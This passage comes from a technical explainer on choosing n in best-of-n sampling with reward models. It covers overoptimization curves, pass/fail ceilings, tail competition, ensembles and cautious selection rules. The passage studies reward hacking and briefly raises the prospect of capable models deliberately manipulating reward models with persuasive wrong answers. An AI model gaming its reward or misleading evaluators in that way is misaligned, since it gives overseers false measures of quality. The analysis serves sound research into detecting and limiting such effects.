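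They also found a bias toward longer summaries that could matter at large n. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the largest reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, human preference first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with it. One model in that experiment had moved about 250 nats from the original. Best-of-n would need n = e^251 to move that far, so this result is evidence about reinforcement learning, not about any n a developer could use.

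A cheaper approach is to train a second reward model on separate human comparisons and use it to predict what people will think of the winners. Chance errors and overfitting in the model that selects the winners then affect the prediction less. *WebGPT* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's web-browsing model, reports that this method predicted human preference well up to n = 64. It warns that the prediction should become too optimistic at large enough n, because selection will favor answers that both reward models overrate.

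### What a gold model can't show

The same warning applies to gold models. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it selected a pothole, which scored 0.55. The pothole had the highest gold score of the three, but a reader who knows the riddle would say that selection went wrong after n = 10.

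Errors like this average out over many prompts only if they are independent of the proxy's errors. In that case, the proxy's validity against human judgment is its correlation with the gold model multiplied by the gold model's correlation with human judgment. If both correlations are 0.7, that validity is 0.49, and the gold curve overstates the initial slope by about 40% even if it has the right shape.

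Shared errors are worse, because they count as successes. In *Helping or Herding?*, for the largest models at n = 64, the winners showed 89% of the gain when scored by reward models that shared their pretraining with the selecting model, and 76% when scored by reward models with separate pretraining. Relying on the first group would overstate the gain by about 17% relative to the second, and even the second group may share errors that come from the training data. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for all their reward models, gold and proxy, and acknowledge that correlation between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to real use.

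Later studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues checked their results against each of their two gold models separately, and against LLM judges from an unrelated family. The judges agreed with the gold score on 85% to 86% of pairs, but they are also language models. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

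A gold model also can't show where raters' choices differ from what they want. If people prefer answers that merely look correct, a gold model trained on their choices will reward those answers, and its curve will keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues also expected that their formula might break down for language models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. A more capable model may write persuasive wrong answers that are rare but rated highly by every available reward model. Finding out whether a large n selects them requires checking the winning answers against the facts.

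## Choosing n when answers are simply right or wrong

Some tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing a program to a specification, have answers that are either right or wrong. The gain from best-of-n is then the increase in the share of prompts that get a right answer. The estimate ρσM_n can be badly wrong for these tasks, since it can predict a share above 100%. It is better to estimate how often the reward model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

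### Why a pass/fail check has a ceiling

When answers are either right or wrong, the simplest reward model passes or fails each one. Unit tests, for example, run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a fraction p of the language model's answers to a prompt are right, right answers pass with probability t, and wrong answers pass with probability f.

1. A single answer is right and passes with probability pt. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f.
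2. The check can't tell one passing answer from another, so the selector may as well return the first one that passes.
3. That answer is right with probability pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), whether it was the first draw or the thousandth.

More draws only make it more likely that something passes. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the probability that a single answer passes, then

share of right answers = (pt/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^n]

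This never falls as n grows, but it can't exceed pt/s. Here are the results for a check that passes every right answer (t = 1), counting a prompt as a failure if nothing passes:

| Share right (p) | Wrong answers that pass (f) | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30% | 68% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
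| 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 5% | 16% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The same check works quite well on the easier prompt but poorly on the harder one. Passing it multiplies an answer's odds of being right by t/f, which is 10 here. That raises the odds from 3 to 7 to 30 to 7 on the easier prompt, but only from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19 on the harder one. For 90% of the passing answers to the harder prompt to be right, t/f would have to be 171, so f could be at most about 0.6%.

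The ceiling is Taylor and Russell's success ratio, the share of hires who turn out satisfactory. In their setting, p is the share of all applicants who would be satisfactory. An employer with more applicants can raise the ratio by raising the passing score, but a fixed set of unit tests has no such score to adjust, so sampling more candidate answers doesn't help once one has passed.

### When a wrong answer costs something

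In the formula, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, but in practice a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, another attempt at a prompt is worthwhile only if pt is greater than c(1 − p)f.

Suppose half of a product's prompts have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.05, with the check from the table (t = 1, f = 0.1). With one attempt per prompt, 68% of the answers that pass are right, but this falls to 58% with unlimited attempts because the later passes come mostly from the hard prompts. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the best limit is six attempts per prompt. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is zero. A developer who could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would do better at c = 1 by sampling the easier kind until an answer passes and never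 attempting the harder kind.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original unit tests to select programs and a much larger set of tests to judge whether those programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set more often when they came from weaker models. For several weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

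One faulty program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

They then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty between 0 and 8 to each wrong program that passed. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough penalties, it was zero. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, so the example with two kinds of prompt fits these results fairly well.

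When errors carried a penalty, Stroebl and colleagues often found that the best number of attempts was below ten. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number could be much higher, especially when the penalty was small. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### What newer measurements add

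*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the formula for the ceiling and extends it to several language models, repeated checks and prompts of varying difficulty. Variation in difficulty can greatly reduce the benefit of extra attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

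Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore measure f again, since the old figure is probably too low. Stroebl and colleagues found the opposite trend in a different measure, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both trends can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the strong model gets 90% of its programs right and the weak model 10%. With the pass rates above, 97% of the strong model's passing programs are right, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

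For reward models that give graded scores, recalibration removes this effect. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama 3.1 model on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each language model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19.

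LLM judges can be very lenient. On MATH-500, a single call to one of eight judges passed 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. That makes t/f only 1.8, so the ceiling for a problem with p = 0.3 is 44%. Taking the majority of nine calls didn't help, because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the share of right answers by 4.8 percentage points at n = 64.

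The strictness of the check should also depend on n. At small n the share of right answers is roughly npt, so rejecting right answers directly lowers it. At large n only the ratio t/f matters, so a stricter check is better if it raises that ratio. Iyengar found this pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With a single attempt, filtering with an LLM judge at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planner for choosing such settings used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one from four attempts on. With two or more attempts, though, returning the attempt the judge scored highest did better than any of the thresholds.

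The planner estimates p, t and f from a small labelled sample and picks the settings with the highest predicted success. On new problems, it came within 0.8 points of the best settings chosen in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

A system that can draw answers one at a time largely avoids having to choose n. In simulations based on programming-contest data, stopping at the first answer that passed gave about the same success as a fixed plan while using 5% to 25% fewer resources. Using the saved resources on unsolved problems raised success by about 0.6 points.

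### What a large n does with graded scores

Best-of-n with a graded score works like a check that gets stricter as n grows. The winner of a thousand draws usually has a score that few responses reach. In the limit, the winner is right as often as the highest-scoring responses are. If the scores are coarse and many responses tie for the top score, this limit is the share of the tied responses that are right.

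This limit can be higher or lower than that of a simple pass/fail check. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak judges and reward models. On MATH-500, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% right answers at n = 4 and 93% at n = 64, well above the about 81% from pass/fail judging. On GPQA, choosing by the same score gave only about 43% right answers, worse than filtering with a single judge call.

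*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares best-of-n with redrawing until a response scores above a threshold. Redrawing did better with the same amount of computation, but both methods approach the same accuracy as computation grows without limit. The paper also shows that results at small n generally can't predict accuracy at large n, because the two depend on different parts of the score distribution.

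At n = 2, the choice matters only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. Best-of-2 therefore beats a single draw exactly when the reward model scores the right answer higher in more than half of such pairs. At large n, success depends on whether the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, and pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of that.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out whether a right or wrong answer is likely to get the top score. Suppose right answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have normal scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. For large enough n, the top-scoring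 answer almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, however large the gap between the means. This happens even without heavy-tailed errors.

The crossover is easy to estimate:

1. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its mean.
2. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).
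3. Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

When the means for right and wrong answers differ by 1 and the spread for right answers is 1.0, n* is about 23 if the spread for wrong answers is 1.4. If that spread is 1.2 instead, n* is over 250,000.

These figures are leading-order estimates. They ignore p, and they use a value for the top score that is too high at ordinary n. More importantly, n* marks the point where the best right and wrong answers score about the same, and accuracy can start falling long before that. The exact accuracies for p = 0.3 and a gap of 1 are:

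| Spread of wrong answers | Correlation of score with correctness | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 30% | 52% | 70% | 82% | 92% |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 30% | 48% | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| 1.4 | 0.33 | 30% | 45% | 46% | 39% | 20% |

With a spread of 1.4, accuracy peaks at 47% near n = 8. With a spread of 1.2, it peaks at 61% near n = 130. It then falls to 42% by the supposed crossover at n = 268,000.

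The peak comes early because a response's chance of being right depends on how common right and wrong answers are at its score. In the last row, that chance rises with the score to about 50% and then falls, so no n can give an accuracy above 50%. Accuracy starts to fall roughly when the typical score of the selected response passes the score where that chance is highest. That score is only about half as many standard deviations above the mean as the crossover. The n needed to reach a score grows exponentially with the square of its distance from the mean, so halving the distance makes n far smaller. Yano and colleagues report that n* matched the peak well in their simulations, but the row for a spread of 1.2 shows that it doesn't always.

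The three reward models have similar correlations, but one is safe at any n in the table and another does harm by n = 1,000. For the model with the lowest correlation, ρσM_n predicts an accuracy of 66% at n = 64, but the actual accuracy is 39%. A developer who has labelled answers should therefore compare the spread of the scores of right and wrong answers on individual prompts, not just the correlation.

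The first row also shows that an imperfect score slows progress even when it does no harm. With p = 0.3 and n = 64, a perfect selector would almost never fail, but the imperfect one still fails 18% of the time. Yano and colleagues prove that with normally distributed scores the failure rate shrinks roughly like a power of n, whereas with a perfect selector it shrinks exponentially.

### How often accuracy turns down in practice

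Yano and colleagues tested the theory on a public collection of answers to maths and programming problems. The collection has 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-n at each n by drawing from the 10,000 responses 1,000 times.

Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases they also had the smaller spread, and when both conditions hold, accuracy eventually falls as n grows. The paper does not give the share of curves that actually turned down, which differs from the 71% because many of the crossovers lie far beyond any usable n. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the paper's summary statistics give an n* of about 20 for one reward model and about 10^17 for another.

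The prediction also depends on the scores being normally distributed far into the tails, and real scores often weren't normal. For one language model on MATH, the scores of wrong answers passed a normality test on only 9% to 45% of problems, depending on which of four related reward models scored them.

Average accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for the four reward models in the table below. Accuracy fell only on some problems, and the paper calls these declines reward hacking.

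| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Hacked problems, n = 32 | Hacked problems, n = 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy can therefore rise even as accuracy on some problems falls sharply. But if a developer must use one n for every problem, choosing a small n to protect those problems would lower overall accuracy. Sampling 256 times as many responses raised average accuracy by only three to six percentage points.

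### Stopping before the fall

If only some problems are at risk, it makes sense to stop early on those and continue on the rest. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels:

1. Draw at least 32 responses to the prompt and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong answers.
3. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, calculate n* from the fitted values.
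4. Stop once the number of responses reaches n*, and return the top scorer so far. Otherwise draw another response and repeat, up to the planned maximum.

With a maximum of 8,192 responses, the rule used 21% to 32% fewer. Overall accuracy barely changed for the three Skywork models and rose from 34.3% to 35.0% for the fourth. Accuracy improved more on the hacked problems, for example from 3.7% to 7.9% in one case and from 5.7% to 11.6% in another.

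Even with the rule, most of the possible accuracy loss on those problems still occurred. Stopping at 32 would have given 15.8% and 19.0% on the same two subsets. One likely reason is that the rule doesn't stop sampling before n*, which can come long after accuracy has peaked. It also can't help when accuracy peaks before 32, as in the example with a peak near n = 8. At intermediate budgets, the rule sometimes lowered overall accuracy slightly. With the Skywork 8B model and a maximum of 512, accuracy was 37.0% with the rule and 37.3% without it.

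Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with the one from Kalayci and colleagues, which stops when another response isn't worth the compute. At an average of 64 responses per problem, the rules did about equally well. At 1,024, the new rule reached 33.9% accuracy, while versions of the older rule reached about 32%. The older rule aims for a high score with little compute and has no check for whether high scores have become a bad sign.

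The new rule can fail because it guesses that the higher group of scores contains the right answers. In 11% of cases, wrong answers scored higher on average. That usually does no harm, since the rule then tends not to stop early. But in 1.4% of cases, right answers had the lower mean and the larger spread. Accuracy can then fall at first and recover at large n, and the rule would stop before the recovery. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means would cut these cases to 0.4%, while keeping most of the cases where stopping can help. The method also assumes that the scores fall into two roughly normal groups, which makes it a doubtful choice for essays.

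### Measuring the curve directly

With labelled problems, a developer can skip the distributional assumptions and measure accuracy at each n. Only responses that beat every earlier score need grading, because the winner stays the same otherwise. The kth response sets a new high score with probability 1/k, so measuring accuracy at every n from 1 to 64 takes fewer than five grades on average per sequence of 64 responses.

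*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) shows that generating the responses takes most of the compute. For 100 questions, one sequence of 64 responses per question, or 6,400 in total, gives an unbiased estimate at every n. But if a developer picks the n with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high by chance, which is the optimizer's curse again. Guarding against this requires a known margin of error that holds for every n at once. With a standard method, a margin of about three percentage points at 95% confidence takes 192,000 responses.

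Sarkar and Baichoo cut this to 79,133 on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Their method visits every question equally often, which removes the variance due to differences between questions, about three quarters of the total at n = 64. It also draws two separate sequences for each question, and the disagreements between them show how much random noise remains.

Few developers would spend that much to choose n, and often they won't need to. Across 185 sets of scored answers, the median accuracy curve was within about three points of its best value by n = 10.

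## Getting more from selection with better or more cautious scoring

Drawing more responses soon adds little quality, so a developer who wants more from selection usually has to improve the scores or use them differently. With a validity of 0.4, best-of-16 gains 0.71 standard deviations of quality. Raising the validity to 0.5 would increase the gain to 0.88. Without a better reward model, reaching 0.88 would require increasing n from 16 to 45. At n = 64, the same improvement in validity would add as much quality as increasing n to about 350.

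Better scoring is also safer than a larger n. The top-scoring response out of 350 has a score that few labelled responses reach, so a developer can't easily check whether the reward model is still accurate at that score.

### Averaging several scorers

Averaging the scores of several reward models can raise validity. Suppose k reward models each have validity ρ and scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of any two correlate at c within prompts.

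1. Each score has a covariance of ρ with quality, measured in standard deviations, so the sum of k scores has a covariance of kρ.
2. The variance of the sum is k, from the scorers' own variances, plus k(k − 1)c from the covariances between them.
3. Dividing kρ by the square root of that variance gives the validity of the sum, which is also the validity of the average:

composite validity = ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

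The table starts from scorers with a validity of 0.4.

| Number of scorers | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

If all the scorers are equally accurate, a composite of two that correlate with each other at 0.3 predicts true quality better than a composite of five that correlate at 0.6. However many scorers a developer adds, the composite's correlation with true quality can't exceed ρ/√c, where ρ is each scorer's correlation with true quality and c is the correlation between scorers.

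If the scorers were correlated only because each tracks quality, the correlation between them would be ρ², or 0.16 here. A correlation of 0.6 means that most of their agreement comes from something else, such as a shared bias toward long answers.

At n = 16, using five scorers with c = 0.6 improves selection as much as raising n to 38 with one scorer. The ensemble needs 16 responses and 80 scores, while the larger n needs 38 of each, so the ensemble uses less compute only if generating a response takes more than about twice as much compute as scoring it. With c = 0.3, the ensemble matches an n of about 155 and always uses less compute.

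Averaging a scorer with a weaker one can give a less valid score than using the stronger one alone. If one scorer has a validity of 0.5, another has 0.3 and they correlate at 0.6, their plain average has a validity of 0.45. Even the best weights would only raise this to 0.5, because the second scorer's validity is what its correlation with the first would produce (0.5 × 0.6). Before adding a second scorer, a developer should therefore check its correlation with the first as well as its validity.

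### Why shared errors survive averaging

The early experiments on ensembles are consistent with this. If the models in *Helping or Herding?* all had similar score spreads, the shares of the gain that other models confirmed (89% with shared pretraining, 76% with separate) are rough estimates of c. The formula then predicts that averaging five models raises validity by only 5% with shared pretraining and 11% with separate. The paper found that both kinds of ensemble beat a single model and that separate pretraining worked better, but that ensembles only reduced reward hacking and did not eliminate it.

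Later work supports this. On maths problems, a majority vote among Iyengar's eight judges would still have accepted at least a third of the wrong answers, because six or more judges passed each of them.

Averaging can even make a shared error more damaging. Suppose five scorers all overrate padding by two standard deviations, as in the earlier padding example, while their errors on ordinary responses are unrelated. Averaging raises validity among ordinary responses from 0.5 to 0.79. It does so by removing noise, which shrinks the spread of scores by 37%. The bonus for padding doesn't shrink, so it grows from 2 standard deviations to 3.2. If the spread of padded responses' scores shrinks in the same proportion, the results are:

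| n | Padded winners, one scorer | Padded winners, five scorers | Average quality, one scorer | Average quality, five scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 21% | 39% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 98% | −0.04 | −0.90 |

A large improvement in validity adds almost nothing to quality at n = 64, and the ensemble is far worse than a single scorer at n = 1,000.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied two more cautious ways to combine scores. One uses the lowest score from any model, and the other uses the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance between models. Coste and colleagues point out that one model's large overestimate can still raise the average, but the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

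That protection reduces validity somewhat when the errors are only noise. For five scorers with normally distributed scores and a validity of 0.4 each, using the lowest score gives a validity of 0.45 at c = 0.6 and 0.51 at c = 0.3, while averaging gives 0.49 and 0.60. Neither cautious rule helps with an error that all the models share, because such an error produces no disagreement. Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. To avoid this, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

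Direct comparisons between responses are another way to raise validity, but their advantage in best-of-2 did not carry over reliably to best-of-4.

### Filtering cheaply, then scoring carefully

A developer with one good but expensive scorer can save it for the most promising responses. Employers call this multiple-hurdle selection. *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* (Mendoza, Bard and colleagues, 2004) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration hired airport screeners. An online application first checked minimum qualifications. Applicants who qualified took a computerised test, which 48% passed. Those who passed then had an interview, a physical test and a medical evaluation, and 86% of them got through.

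Suppose best-of-n sampling uses two scorers. The first takes little compute and has a validity of 0.3, the second takes more compute and has a validity of 0.6, and their scores correlate at 0.5. The language model generates 64 responses, the first scorer narrows them to those it scores highest, and the second selects the final response from that group.

| Responses that reach the expensive scorer | Approximate gain (standard deviations) | Share of the maximum |
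| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (cheap scorer decides alone) | 0.70 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.12 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.33 | 95% |
| 32 | 1.38 | 98% |
| 64 (no filter) | 1.41 | 100% |

Passing eight responses on to the expensive scorer achieves 89% of the possible gain with an eighth of the expensive scoring. If those eight were chosen at random, the gain would be only 0.85.

The filter discards many good responses. When it keeps eight of the 64, they include the response that the final scorer would have picked from the full set only about half the time, and the truly best response about a third of the time. Average quality falls only slightly because other good responses usually remain. Losing the best response would matter more on a task such as a hard proof, where perhaps one response in 64 is right and the runner-up is worthless.

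A filter should therefore be lenient. Leniency also limits the damage from the low-compute scorer's worst errors, since a response it overrates still has to beat the other remaining responses on the high-compute score. But if the low-compute scorer underrates a whole class of good responses, they never reach the high-compute scorer.

Filtering also complicates validation. Mendoza and colleagues show that among people who passed two hurdles, each test's correlation with performance is biased, but a regression of performance on both tests is unbiased under the usual assumptions. A developer who has labels only for the finalists can therefore regress quality on both scores. If the first score still predicts quality once the second is known, the final choice should use both. In the example, the first score adds nothing because it is effectively a rough copy of the second.

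### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n returns each response with a probability proportional to e^(λ·score), instead of always returning the top scorer. λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If four responses score 1.5, 1, 0 and −1, soft best-of-n with a λ of 2 returns them 70%, 26%, 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. A λ of zero makes all responses equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

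*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that sets λ or n using a sample of responses that have both reward scores and measurements of true quality. It first converts the scores to percentiles. For soft best-of-n, it then looks for the λ at which score and quality are uncorrelated among the selected responses. This condition is much like the one for the turning point in n.

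The search relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as n grows. The paper states this for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose responses are right if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold if quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the score rises.

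In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n with the same number of responses. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences. When quality rose and then fell as λ or n increased, they could find the peak by tuning either one. When the reward model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's preferences, the best λ was zero.

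Comparing the two methods at equal n overstates the benefit of soft selection, because a developer can also lower n. When scores are percentiles and the pool is large, soft best-of-n with λ = 17 returns the same average percentile as best-of-16. Its KL divergence is 1.833 nats, the minimum possible for that average percentile, compared with 1.835 for best-of-16. Soft selection therefore gains almost nothing over best-of-n with a well-chosen n and uses more samples, so it makes sense mainly when n is already fixed.

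Two other rules limit how far selection can go, however large the pool. Inference-time pessimism, from Huang and colleagues, sets a cut-off score and returns a response above it with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the pool. With 640 responses and M = 64, this means a random choice among the ten highest scorers.

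The table compares the rules on the earlier examples with a curved relationship and with padded responses. It gives the highest average quality each rule can reach when someone who knows the true quality chooses its setting. The last three rules draw on an unlimited pool.

| Rule | Curved relationship | Padded responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain best-of-n | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Soft selection on normally distributed scores | 0.63 | 0.47 |
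| Probability proportional to distance above a cut-off | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | 0.71 | 0.81 |

None of the cautious rules does much better than plain best-of-n at its best n. Soft selection does much worse unless the developer first converts the scores to percentiles, because the exponential gives too much weight to extreme scores. With the last two rules, drawing more responses does no further harm once their setting is right, but finding that setting takes the same labels as finding the best n.

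### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the amount of caution separately for each prompt, using only the scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw N responses and scale their scores so that the highest possible score is 1.
2. Take the top √N scores and measure how tightly they crowd towards 1. If the top three scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and the fourth is 0.80, their gaps from 1 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, against 0.20 for the fourth. The crowding index κ is the average of log(0.20/gap), or 0.79.
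3. Calculate α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts.
4. Choose a response with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1)·score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)). When α is near 1 this is soft best-of-n, and when α is 2 the probability rises only linearly with the score.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for the crowded case, where many scores are close to the maximum, although the term usually refers to rare extreme values. They derive an upper bound on the loss from imperfect selection and use it to argue for cautious selection in the crowded case and greedy selection when high scores are rare. Proving that greedy selection does worse in the crowded case would require a lower bound on its loss.

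They tested the method on three sets of maths and multiple-choice questions and one set of open-ended prompts, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, the performance of plain and soft best-of-n often rose and then fell, while that of the linear rule levelled off early. The new method usually matched or beat the best of them.

The linear rule may have been a weak baseline. As written in the paper, it has no cut-off, so even at its most selective setting, a response that scores 0.9 is less than twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues' version has a cut-off and can be much more selective.

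Inferring how cautious to be from scores alone also has problems. Stretching the top of the score scale changes κ without changing how responses rank, and crowded high scores may simply mean that the prompt is easy. Because κ₀ is a median, the method treats half of all prompts as relatively risky even if the reward model is excellent. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

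### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A developer can keep the same selection rule but lower the scores that seem least trustworthy. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. Training needs prompts and responses but no labels.

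The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a weak reward model, OASST, and trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K's training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
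| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K, but on the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. These results are good evidence that the reward model was useless at large n, but much weaker evidence that the penalty would improve a good reward model.

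Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 and a short, correct one 976th. The penalty moved the wrong answer to 996th and the correct one to first. Only the correct answer followed the required format.

At n = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% when the network learned to reproduce the reward model's features and 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a random network's output. A larger network that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately did slightly worse, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

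The paper proves that, in a simplified model with linear rewards, the penalty's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(log n). Its relative shortfall from perfect selection shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof assumes that the penalty identifies the directions in which the reward model is wrong. In practice, an unfamiliar response that the penalty marks down can be unusually good, so the method suits routine tasks better than a search for original ideas.

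### Is plain best-of-n good enough?

Huang and colleagues argue that a more cautious selection rule can do better than best-of-n, at least when the aim is high average quality. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between reward and true quality over ordinary responses. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to n, and the harm from errors can grow like ε√n. But a small n may miss the good responses. With the best choice of n, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), while under their cautious rule it is proportional to ε. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, these losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

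Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favourably because they measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a random one in a direct comparison. They measure the reward model's error by the share of random pairs that it orders wrongly. When success means win rate, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues' rule can do much worse. Too large an n still does harm, so they propose the random choice from the top 1/M. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method where that protection is unnecessary.

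The two results are compatible because they concern different goals and different kinds of error. Each describes the worst case, and the guarantees are very loose. If a reward model orders 65% of pairs correctly, Sriraman and Block's limit on the harm from errors exceeds 1 by n = 3, which is uninformative because a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

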